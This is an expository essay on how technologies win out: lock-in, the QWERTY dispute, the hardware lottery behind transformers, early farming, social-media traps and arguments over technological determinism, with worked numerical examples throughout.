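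Stewart Pollens, an expert on historical instruments, calls the accident theory "spurious" because of what we know about how the makers worked. Makers in Cremona followed strict rules of proportion from the early sixteenth century. Stradivari placed and shaped his f-holes with drafting instruments and templates. Late in life, Guarneri "del Gesù" cut long, open holes, which Pollens regards as intentional departures from the norm. He adds that these few eccentric years skew the whole curve of f-hole length, and that the graph would show f-holes returning to their usual length if it included later makers.

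Pollens also disputes that violins were selected for loudness. In his view, loudness was not the main goal before the age of large concert halls, and when players wanted more volume, craftsmen altered the plates, necks and strings but not the f-holes. Nia and colleagues found that the experimental violins of the nineteenth century were acoustically weaker, but Pollens says that violins with simple slots failed because they looked ugly.

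He has the better case on intention, at least for del Gesù. But his evidence leaves open whether del Gesù knew what longer holes would do. Del Gesù may have wanted a louder violin, or he may have liked how longer holes looked. The violins' bodies grew along with the holes, which kept the resonance within about a semitone of the usual pitch, so somebody was probably listening to the results, which a maker can do without a theory. *A data-driven approach to violin making* describes Cremona as a place of constant experiment and says that even now there is no clear explanation of which violin shape is preferable. If so, the makers may have tried things on purpose and kept what worked, with little idea of why it worked.

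### Wings chosen before anyone flew them

The Wright brothers tried to predict how a glider would perform before they built it. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures. Before building another, they spent that autumn testing up to two hundred small model wings in a wooden wind tunnel in their bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio.

The calculation they were trying to repair was

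L = k · V² · S · C_L

Here L is the lift in pounds, V the speed through the air in miles per hour and S the wing area in square feet. C_L depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The number k converts speed into air pressure, and for more than a century engineers had generally used 0.005. The Wrights concluded from their own measurements that k was about 0.0033.

For a machine that weighs 750 pounds with its pilot, flies at 30 miles an hour and has a C_L of 0.5, the old value of k gives a wing area of 750 / (0.005 × 900 × 0.5), or about 333 square feet. The corrected value gives about 505. A builder who used the old value would have made the wings a third too small, and the machine would not have left the ground at that speed. The aeroplane the Wrights flew in December 1903 weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot and had 510 square feet of wing.

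The Wrights' wind tunnel also showed them that long, narrow wings gave more lift for their drag than short, broad ones of the same area. They built the 1902 glider accordingly, and its lift agreed well with their calculations. This successful prediction is good evidence that they improved the glider by design. The tunnel helps explain why the brothers were ahead of other inventors, who had to build whole aircraft to learn what the Wrights learned by testing pieces of metal a few inches long.

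The Wright brothers' wind tunnel tests did not reveal every problem with their 1902 glider. It had a fixed vertical tail, and in some turns it slid sideways and spun into the sand. The brothers worked out the cause after several such accidents and made the tail movable.

### What "blind" means

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that all new knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention. He called a variation blind if the person trying it does not already know that it will work, so a blind variation need not be random. The Wright brothers chose the shapes of their model wings systematically, but the wings were still blind variations because the brothers needed the wind tunnel to find out which was best. On Campbell's view, any foresight they had came from earlier trials, their own or other people's.

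One can object that this makes Campbell's theory hard to disprove, because few inventors are certain of success and so nearly every invention counts as blind. His idea is more useful if we treat blindness as a matter of degree and ask how many failures it takes to get one success, and how much time and money each failure uses.

In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer, applied Campbell's idea of vicarious trials to engineering. Engineers replace a trial of the real thing with a calculation or a test on a model. Campbell compared such substitutes to a ship's radar, which detects rocks before the ship hits them. A bad wing tested in a wind tunnel wastes an afternoon but doesn't kill a pilot, so engineers can try more designs, and stranger ones. They still work by trial and error, but most of the errors happen in tests where they do little harm.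 AI researchers do something similar when they test an idea on a small model before training a large one.

Substitutes for understanding work best when engineers can test one part at a time. On the Lille wheel, each of the four weights affects the balance and inertia of the whole, so a student who knows no physics has to search all 20,736 combinations. If the weights acted independently, the student could find the best position for each in turn, in at most 48 trials. A bow is even harder to improve one part at a time, since a change to the string that speeds up the arrow may also make the bow vibrate. The Wrights could study lift separately from much of the rest of the aircraft, but the failure that surprised them came from how the wings and tail interacted in a turn.

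A successful prediction doesn't always require understanding either. Vincenti describes how David Davis, an independent inventor, offered the Consolidated Aircraft company a wing profile in 1937 that he had derived from his own formula. The formula made little sense to aerodynamicists. Engineers at the California Institute of Technology tested a model, and the results were so good that they checked the wind tunnel for errors. Consolidated used the wing on the B-24 bomber, and American factories built more than 18,000 of the planes. Later research suggested that the shape happened to keep air flowing smoothly over more of its surface than other wings did, which nobody knew when the company chose it.

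## Do the technologies that win make people better off?

Consolidated chose Davis's wing because it did well in a test of what the company wanted. Few technologies face such a test before they spread. A technology can win and still disappoint its users in two ways. A worse tool may beat a better one, as when an office learns an awkward program because all its customers already use it. Or a tool may benefit each person who adopts it but harm the adopters as a group. For example, one person at a concert can see better by standing on a box, but if everyone does it, they all have to carry boxes and see no better than before.

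These problems call for different remedies. The office would gladly change programs if its customers changed on the same day. The concertgoers need an agreement to leave their boxes at home, since better boxes wouldn't solve their problem.

### A lead that nobody can close

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how a worse technology can win without anyone making a mistake. In its model, two new technologies compete to replace an old one. Each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because engineers learn from its use or because users benefit from having what others have. People choose one at a time, in random order, and each permanently adopts whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment.

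Half the people start with a preference for A and half with a preference for B. For someone in the B group, the two are worth

A: a + s · n_A
B: b + s · n_B

where n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already chosen each, s is what each earlier adopter adds, and b is larger than a. She switches to A when

n_A − n_B > (b − a) / s

If some people prefer B by 2 units and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 units to its value, then once A leads by more than 2 / 0.1 = 20 users, even those people choose A, and the lead can only grow. Economists call this lock-in, and B can lock in the same way if it gets ahead first.

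Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, as if by the toss of a coin. If both groups have equally strong preferences, it takes 441 choices on average for one technology to get 21 ahead, and either is equally likely to do so. An observer who knew everyone's tastes could predict that one technology would take the market but not which one. Arthur worked out the odds in an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). If the A group's preference is only half as strong as the B group's, A still wins about one time in three.

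In that example, half the people end up with their second choice whichever technology wins. The loss is clearer when the technologies improve at different rates. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, A is worth 10 at the start and gains 0.1 with each adopter, and B is worth 8 and gains 0.2. The first person takes A because it is worth more, which makes A even better for the second person, and B never gets a user. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 28.

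A government could have tipped this market towards B at the start by paying the first ten adopters enough to make up the difference, about 11 units in total. After 100 people have chosen A, it would have to subsidise 60 adopters, at a total cost of about 366 units. But the subsidy is cheapest before anyone has used either technology, when it is hardest to know that B would improve faster.

Lock-in happens only when a technology's returns rise with use. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first, so other sources of electricity keep a share of the market. Two technologies can also share a market if the gains from experience run out before either gets far enough ahead to take all of it. Some lock-in is harmless. Arthur mentions the 1433 clock in Florence cathedral, whose hands turn anticlockwise. That convention died out after about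 1550, apparently without making anyone worse off.

A technology's early lead can also come from someone's deliberate effort. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes their dominance largely to the United States Navy, which developed them heavily for submarines. When a civilian market appeared, the alternatives that experts considered better were not ready, and by the time they were, light water was entrenched. The navy created the lead for its own purpose, and increasing returns then led power companies with a different purpose to use the same kind of reactor. This history therefore gives some support to both accounts of technological change.

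It is usually harder to show that the losing technology would have been better. Arthur suggests that steam cars might have been preferable to petrol cars if engineers had developed both equally. He cites a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam engine for a car could weigh about the same as a conventional one and use no more fuel. But petrol engines have had a century of improvement on the road, and a design study is weak evidence of how steam engines would have turned out with the same development.

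### Was QWERTY the wrong keyboard?

The keyboard is the case economists have argued about most. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, built a typewriter whose typebars jammed if a typist struck keys in quick succession. He rearranged its alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. They moved the R into the top row, which let a salesman impress customers by quickly typing "TYPE WRITER" from that row alone.

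This did not make QWERTY's success inevitable. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival typewriters had no typebars to jam, and some came with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held the letters DHIATENSOR, which can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

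David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the beginning. Typists wanted to learn the keyboard they would find in most offices, and offices wanted the machines that most typists could use. Putting different keys on a typewriter was also becoming cheap, while retraining a typist remained expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David concluded that competition had driven the industry to standardise too early, and on "the wrong system".

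David's evidence that QWERTY was the wrong keyboard layout came mainly from a rival layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He reported that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, the faster typing it allowed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They reported that Dvorak himself was the navy's chief expert in time-and-motion studies when the navy ran its trial. They gave more weight to Earle Strong's 1956 test for the US government. Strong's typists needed more than 25 days of practice, four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speed on the Dvorak keyboard. With further training, they improved more slowly than typists who had extra practice on QWERTY.

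David argued that profit-seeking employers ignored a ten-day payback because an employer who pays to retrain typists may lose them to a competitor, so only an organisation like the wartime navy would try it. But this doesn't explain why typists didn't pay for the training themselves, if ten days at work would have covered the cost. Today people can change their keyboard layout in their computer's settings, but hardly anyone does. For people who already type, the gain is probably too small to be worth the trouble.

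A FindLaw reference article defines lock-in as being stuck with something worse than an available alternative. David's story is good evidence that a market can settle on a standard early and keep it after the original reason has gone, but it is weak evidence for lock-in in this stricter sense. A column republished by the Independent Institute overreaches in the other direction when it concludes that the QWERTY standard is efficient and that there is no market failure. About 40 keys can be arranged in some 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways, so finding that one rival isn't clearly better doesn't show that QWERTY is the best layout.

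Later work has mostly made the harm look smaller. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, argues that the layout was technically inefficient only between Dvorak's invention and the arrival of the personal computer, when typing pools copied out other people's documents. People who compose at the keyboard are limited by how fast they think rather than how fast they type. *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts a 2009 experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who tested whether participants in a market would stay with an inferior product and found no case in which they did. They concluded that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. That conclusion seems too strong for a laboratory experiment, in which a market lasts hours rather than decades and nobody has to relearn a skill.

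### Ideas that fit the chips

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that something similar happens in computer science. A research idea may win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. Researchers had the main methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the huge number of multiplications involved. Graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games, can do many of these at once. Hooker writes that a 2012 project used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images, and that a year later researchers did the same with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

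Gamers paid for better graphics chips, much as the navy paid for better reactors, and in both cases the largest effect was on somebody else's choice of technology. Unlike the reactor, though, the neural network had been held back by bad luck with hardware. Its history shows that a good idea can lose for decades and eventually win.

Since Hooker wrote, chips and ideas have become more closely matched. Most current language models use the transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They claimed as one advantage that a computer can process all the words of a training text in parallel, whereas the recurrent networks then in favour processed them in order. In 2022 the chip maker Nvidia built a "Transformer Engine" into its H100 chip. Returns rise as they do in Arthur's model, because each transformer that a company trains makes such chips more worthwhile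 to build, and the chips make the next transformer cheaper to train.

They haven't shut out every alternative. In *Mamba* (2023), Gu and Dao revived the recurrent approach by reorganising its calculations to run fast on graphics chips. *Kimi Linear* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model that uses a recurrent method in three of every four attention layers and the transformer's full attention in the fourth. A new design can therefore compete without new hardware if its inventors can make it fit existing chips, which supports Hooker's point about what an idea needs to win. Some design that fits today's chips badly might have been better, but as with the steam car, we don't know, because nobody has spent comparable sums on finding out.

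### Why did farming spread?

A typist stuck with QWERTY is still better off than someone with only a pen, but early farming may have left people worse off. People in the Near East began to grow crops roughly 12,000 years ago. *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (Samuel Bowles, 2011) estimates how many calories an hour of farming or foraging brought in, using archaeological evidence and records of foragers and of farmers who had hand tools and plenty of land. The estimates count the time people spend storing and processing food as well as getting it, and allow for the long wait before a harvest and the risk of relying on a few crops. They are uncertain, but they don't fit the obvious explanation for the switch, that the first farmers got more food for an hour's work than foragers did.

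Skeletons also suggest that early farmers were less healthy than the people before them. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation suggests relatively reduced health for early European farmers* (Marciniak et al., 2022) compares the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans, estimated from their bones, with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to these predictions, people from the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, were on average 3.8 centimetres shorter than people from earlier periods. Children who eat badly or are often ill tend to become shorter adults, so the gap suggests worse health. Height then recovered over the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages. With a fuller adjustment for ancestry, the Neolithic gap shrank to 2.8 centimetres, and a gap of that size could be due to chance.

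Farming could still spread because it feeds more people from the same land, even if each of them works harder. Families who stay in one place can also have children closer together, since a mother doesn't have to carry a toddler from camp to camp. If farmers begin as 1% of a region's population and their numbers grow just 0.1% a year faster than the foragers', they will make up half the population after about 4,600 years without any forager taking up farming. Migration did play a large part in farming's spread across Europe. In *Early farmers from across Europe directly descended from Neolithic Aegeans* (2016), Hofmanová and colleagues used ancient DNA to trace early European farmers back to people around the Aegean Sea.

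Private property also helped farming spread. People in a band that shares all its food have little reason to spend months tending a field. Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi, in *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (2013), argue that farming and private property had to emerge together. Herds of wild animals are nearly impossible to own, but a family can mark out and defend a field, a house or a store of grain. In their simulations, the two rarely take hold together, but when they do, they spread because they benefit the groups that adopt them. Bowles also thinks that farming made groups stronger in war. Once a valley held more people than hunting and gathering could feed, its inhabitants could no longer go back, even if they wanted to.

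In *The Osteological Paradox* (1992), Wood and colleagues pointed out that illness takes time to mark a bone, so a skeleton without marks may belong to someone who died quickly, and one with marks to someone strong enough to survive for years. A larger share of marked skeletons might therefore indicate a healthier population. This is a serious problem for counts of lesions but less of one for comparisons of height. Bowles's figures come largely from peoples of recent centuries, who may differ from those of 12,000 years ago. The figures are also averages. A forager could gain by planting a small plot beside her camp, even if farming yielded less on average, as long as an hour there brought in more than her least productive hour of gathering.

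In *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), Andrea Matranga suggests why farming might have been a good choice even with a lower average yield. He argues that more extreme seasons led people to settle down so they could store food for the lean months, and that settled people then took up farming. A family that ate a little less over the year but no longer starved in winter might well have thought itself better off.

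If Matranga is right, the first farmers may have gained by farming, but their descendants did not necessarily gain too. Each generation could decide sensibly given how many neighbours it had, while the growing population used up the benefit. Farming also allowed many more people to live, and whether more people with harder lives is an improvement is an ethical question that we can't answer by studying bones.

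### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

Researchers have asked students whether they would prefer a world without social media, a question no one can ask Neolithic farmers about farming. In 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 American college students for *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. The experimenters would later draw an offer at random, and a student would receive it only if her answers showed that she would accept it. A student who exaggerated might miss a payment she would have been happy with, so the best strategy was to answer honestly.

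The researchers then described a plan to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at a university if two thirds of its students signed up. They asked each student how much she would need to be paid to deactivate her account if the others had been asked to do the same, and how much she would need to be paid, or would pay, to have everyone's account deactivated, including her own.

| Average value for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
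|---|---|---|
| Payment users required to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users required to leave when others had been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same, with non-users included | $43 | $9 |

The first row, the usual measure of what a free product is worth to its users, suggests that both apps do a lot of good. The third row suggests the opposite because it compares using the app with a world without it, while the first compares using the app with leaving it when others stay. Let u(1) be the value of using TikTok while others use it, and u(0) the value of staying off it while others use it, both measured against a world without TikTok. The average user would have to be paid $55 to leave by herself, so u(1) − u(0) = 55. She would pay $24 for everyone to leave, so u(1) = −24 and u(0) = −79. She is $24 worse off because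 TikTok exists, but she keeps her account because she would be $79 worse off as the only person without it.

Fear of missing out seems to be a large part of this. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that, among users who wished the app they used were gone, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave that fear as their main reason for staying. When the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, students on average wanted everyone to keep them, so the students weren't simply hostile to technology.

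There are several reasons for caution. Only 57% of the students who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who agreed may have been unusually keen to quit. The students thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had about a 45% chance of happening, although Bursztyn and colleagues found that those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less. The results also depend on how the question is asked. By the money measure, 60% of TikTok users would be better off without it, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, the figure was 46% by the money measure, and 57% said they would prefer a world without it. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the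 finding. There is strong evidence that many students feel trapped, but it is much less clear that Instagram does its users more harm than good.

Parents seem to face a similar problem with AI. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Britain and Canada what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child's schoolwork. The average offer rose by more than 60% when the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. The researchers told some parents about a field experiment in which students who had used an AI system scored nearly 20% lower on a later test without it. Those parents became more pessimistic about AI, and 57% of them preferred a world in which no students used it, compared with 44% of the other parents. But they were willing to pay as much for the subscription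 as the others were.

Competition between parents would explain this pattern. A parent who believes that AI weakens her child's reasoning may still buy it if her child's classmates have it, while supporting a ban. But competition is probably not the whole explanation. In *AI for homework* (ECONtribute, 2026), only about 20% of parents gave fear of their child falling behind as the reason for their decision.

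### When do private gain and collective goals agree?

Cases like these attract research because they are surprising. Most of the time people buy a tool, such as reading glasses, because it helps them, and it still helps them when their neighbours buy one too.

The long-run record also makes it hard to believe that competition usually selects harmful technologies. Average life expectancy worldwide rose from 32 years in 1900 to 71 in 2021, according to Our World in Data, a research group that compiles long-run statistics. The Maddison Project, which reconstructs historical incomes, estimates that the average person now earns more than ten times as much as in 1820, after inflation. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured only about 2% of the value of new technology in the United States between 1948 and 2001, and that most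 of the rest went to consumers.

These figures don't show that buyers' choices alone made people better off. Much of the improvement in health came from sewers, clean water and vaccination, which governments often paid for or made compulsory. An estimate based on costs and prices, like Nordhaus's, also leaves out what a product does to people who don't buy it. The $55 that students wanted for giving up TikTok has the same limitation.

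Private gain is most likely to match collective goals when buyers know what they are getting, when their purchases have little effect on anyone else, and when they can give the product up later without losing much. Reading glasses meet all three conditions. A customer can tell within a minute whether they work, her wearing them has little effect on other people, and she can easily stop using them.

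Patients often can't tell whether a medicine cured them or they would have recovered anyway, so many governments require trials before a company may sell a drug. A person who likes a chatbot's answer may also be unable to tell whether it is true. But the parents' experiment shows that informing buyers isn't enough when one person's purchase puts pressure on others.

A technology can also benefit people who don't use it. Someone who gets vaccinated protects the people around her, so too few people would get vaccinated if everyone considered only their own benefit. Technologies like this may lose, or spread too slowly, even though almost everyone would gain from them.

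People's freedom to give up a technology depends on what other people do. The early farmers lost it when their valleys filled with people, a baker loses it when her competitors' mixers bring down the price of bread, and a country may lose it when its rivals keep a weapon it would like to give up. Sellers can also take it away on purpose. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can increase demand without improving its product, by making life worse for people who don't use it. TikTok, for example, hides the comments on its videos from people without an account, and X doesn't let them read full threads.

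## Would the same technologies arrive whatever people chose?

Technological determinists doubt that people's decisions about which technologies to build matter much. They hold that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Karl Marx expressed the second idea when he wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord", and the steam mill society with the industrial capitalist. Most historians disagree. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, reports that those who study the origins of technologies closely generally see them as social products that democracies can control.

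The strongest recent case for determinism comes from three entrepreneurs. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that people will end up with much the same inventions, in a similar order and by similar means, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Their argument has five steps:

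1. People often invent the same thing independently at about the same time, so inventions appear when their prerequisites are in place.
2. Societies that never met developed similar technologies, so a problem often has only one efficient solution.
3. Bans fail when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.
4. AI that replaces workers will offer such advantages. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.
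5. Full automation of work is therefore inevitable.

They cite the printing press, British machinery and strong encryption as cases where bans failed. They set aside two counterexamples, nuclear power because it has substitutes and human cloning because it would take decades to yield a return. All three authors work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They gain if readers think resistance is pointless, which is a good reason to check their evidence but doesn't make their argument wrong.

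### How often do two people invent the same thing?

People do invent the same thing independently at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that the world still uses to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases in 1922, and according to (Roughly) Daily (2025), the sociologist Robert Merton had identified more than 260 by 1961. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) concluded that all discoveries are in principle multiple, and that the ones made only once need a special explanation. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) that two or more teams reached almost every famous invention independently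 at nearly the same time.

Such lists can't show how often people independently invent the same thing, because nobody has counted the inventions that only one person made. Merton's 260 cases would be about half of 500 discoveries but a negligible share of five million. Historians also look hardest for rivals to famous inventors. The count also depends on how broadly one describes an invention, since two people may both have invented "the telephone" but not the same transmitter. Michaël Bikard, who compiled a dataset of 10,927 pairs of twin scientific papers, writes in INSEAD Knowledge that a discovery "lies in the eyes of the beholder".

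To get a rate, researchers need a record of all the ideas in some field, duplicated or not. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, brings together several attempts:

| What researchers counted | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|
| Scientists' research projects, 1966 survey | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | at most 5.6% |
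| US patent applications, about 1996–2012 | about 0.02% |

The survey figure comes from Warren Hagstrom, who questioned 1,947 academics. 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on, and Clancy doubles that number because the average project was presumably half finished. Yet 63% had been beaten to a result at least once in their careers. The two answers are compatible because a scientist who takes on 40 projects, with a 2.5% risk on each, has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once. Most scientists can therefore have been scooped even though few discoveries have a second discoverer. The patent figure counts only formal disputes over who invented first, so it leaves out rivals who saw that they had lost and never applied.

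Merton answered low figures like these by arguing that scientists hurry to publish because they expect someone else to reach the same result, and that those who are beaten to it usually drop the work. As John Hedley Brooke summarises the argument, a discovery with one author may therefore be a multiple discovery cut short when one scientist published first. The best support comes from unpublished results, which later discoverers could not have read. The chemist Henry Cavendish left many of his findings unpublished, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts Merton's point that other scientists rediscovered them.

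Most ideas are probably less safe than Cavendish's. If the chance that somebody else will publish an idea stays at 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is between 54% and 67%. But this treats all ideas as equally attractive, and a simple model shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose each possible discovery has μ independent discoverers on average, and the number varies at random according to the Poisson distribution, which describes rare and unconnected events. Among the discoveries that anyone makes, the share with two or more discoverers is

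1 − μ / (e^μ − 1)

For 3% of discoveries to have more than one discoverer, μ must be about 0.06, and then people miss 94% of the possible discoveries in the period. If μ is 1, 42% of discoveries have more than one discoverer and people miss only 37% of the possible ones.

In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later researchers cited the new work instead of the old. Some discoveries had far more discoverers than a Poisson model would predict. Li and colleagues agree with Merton that discoveries come from their historical context rather than from individual genius. However, two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same idea.

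Many people probably pursue the few ideas that look important, while most ideas have no one else working on them. Clancy also thinks duplication is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. This supports Barnett and colleagues' argument more than the average rates do, since plenty of people can see how valuable a machine that could do any job would be.

Their claim about timing, that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist, is weaker. They point out that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, offers the maser, the forerunner of the laser, as a counterexample. Its scientific and technical ingredients existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. Potter suspects that such waits are common, but nobody has counted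 those either.

Researchers who lose contact also begin to work on different things. During the First World War, scientists' citations of work from the enemy side fell by 85%, and according to Clancy, the titles of the two sides' articles became less similar each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed subfields in which Americans did little work. Persi Diaconis of Harvard was stuck on a problem for twenty years, and later learned that Soviet scientists had studied problems of that kind extensively. Mathematicians who work in isolation from each other do not necessarily make the same discoveries in the same order, even though the underlying mathematics is the same.

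### What the Aztecs lacked

The peoples separated longest in the essay are the Aztecs and the Spaniards who reached Mexico under Hernán Cortés in 1519. Their ancestors had lived apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, cities on a rectangular grid, currency, monumental stone buildings, nobles and tax officials. This is good evidence that some solutions recur. Farming, cities and states arose several times without contact, probably because something in people's circumstances pushed them that way.

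The comparison leaves out that the Spaniards had iron tools, guns and ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs had not developed. Barnett and colleagues also list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations share. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply for the Cosmos Institute, Luke Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, although the Maya built paved roads, one more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and he takes the absence of wheeled transport as a sign that societies choose among technologies. But Europeans had carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common there in the Middle Ages. People may overlook a useful device for a very long time, which is a problem for determinists but isn't evidence that societies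 choose their technologies.

There are also fewer independent cases than civilisations, because societies across much of Europe and Asia borrowed from one another. Spain's numerals, including the zero, came from India through the Arab world, and its paper and gunpowder originated in China. It is also easy to define civilisation in a way that guarantees convergence. *No True Scotland*, an essay on the contingency of technology, warns that anyone who calls a society a civilisation because it has stone monuments and a standing army will find that all civilisations have them. Cahokia, near modern St Louis, became a complex and hierarchical society without writing, so a survey limited to literate societies would miss it.

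The Spaniards brought the wheel to Mexico, but a determinist may still point to the wheels in Mexico City today as evidence that the technology arrives if we wait long enough. Drago objects that a theory that allows any delay and counts borrowing as discovery can never be proved wrong.

### Deciding what a bicycle is for

Even when everyone ends up with the same machine, people may have had to agree on what it was for. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued this in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), using the history of the bicycle.

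In the 1870s the standard bicycle had pedals fixed to a huge front wheel. Each turn of the pedals turned the wheel once, so a bigger wheel made the bicycle faster. It also put the rider higher up, and hitting a stone could throw him over the handlebars. Athletic young men enjoyed showing that they could ride it, while women in long skirts and older men wanted something they could mount safely. The bicycle worked for the young men but not for the others. Pinch and Bijker conclude that we can't explain a design's success by saying that it worked, because whether it worked depended on which users one asked.

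Inventors responded with tricycles, smaller front wheels and machines with a chain to the back wheel. In 1888 John Dunlop patented an air-filled tyre meant to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who didn't mind vibration, laughed at the tyre until riders using it started winning races. Racers then saw it as a way to go faster, and they and ordinary riders could agree on the low "safety" bicycle that we still use. According to Pinch and Bijker, the design took nineteen years to settle, from 1879 to 1898.

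Pinch and Bijker's study shows that riders had no shared standard of a good bicycle at the start, but it gives weaker evidence that another design could have won. Racers had always cared about speed, and a geared chain let a small wheel go as far per turn of the pedals as a large one, so the conflict between speed and safety that had divided riders largely disappeared. The cycling historian Nick Clayton has also disputed parts of their account.

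### Why a country has less choice than a cyclist

The political scientist Allan Dafoe thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, depending on the scale they look at. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he complains that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss claims they dislike. He would rather apply it to any claim that puts more weight on technology's autonomy, meaning its tendency to develop without anyone's direction, and on its power to shape society. Both are matters of degree, and a technology can have much of one and little of the other. For example, a weapon that a government designed deliberately may transform warfare, while undirected competition among phone makers may change only the size of screens.

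Writers also disagree about where the determinism comes from. Bruce Bimber, in Smith's collection, distinguished three versions. In the normative version, people stop judging technology by ethical or political standards and judge it by efficiency instead. In the nomological version, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology allow only one course of development, whatever people want. The third version claims only that technologies have effects nobody intended. Barnett and colleagues need something close to the nomological version, with economic incentives added to the laws of nature, because a society that adopted efficiency as its standard could adopt a different one.

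The answer depends on scale. A close study of one product shows people arguing and changing their minds, while a comparison of whole economies over centuries shows farming, metalworking and steam power spreading across most of the world. Probability partly explains the difference. If ten countries decide separately whether to build a new weapon, and each has a 70% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%, and once one country has the weapon, the others have to reconsider.

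Dafoe calls his mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Societies adopt different technologies and institutions for many reasons, and some of these make a society richer or stronger in war. The richer and stronger societies conquer their neighbours, outgrow them or frighten them into copying. Over time the surviving societies come to resemble each other, without intending to. People can still choose, but choices that leave their society poorer or weaker than its rivals tend not to last. Dafoe treats this as a special case of what he calls sociotechnical selectionism, in which technologies can also be selected for reasons other than wealth and military power. For example, cyclists' tastes can decide between two bicycles because no country's survival depends on the result.

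From the 1630s Japan's military rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, restricted foreign trade and travel, and with no serious foreign enemy they could leave their armies much as they were for two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships, some of them steam-powered, to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate could not drive them off, and in 1858 it signed treaties that limited its control over its own tariffs. Rebels overthrew it in 1868 and set up a government in the name of the Meiji emperor, with the slogan "rich country, strong army". The new government abolished the feudal domains in 1871, opened a railway in 1872 and introduced conscription in 1873, which ended the samurai's privileged place as warriors. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. Many of the rebels had wanted to expel the foreigners and preserve the old order, but they had to dismantle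 much of that order to keep Japan independent.

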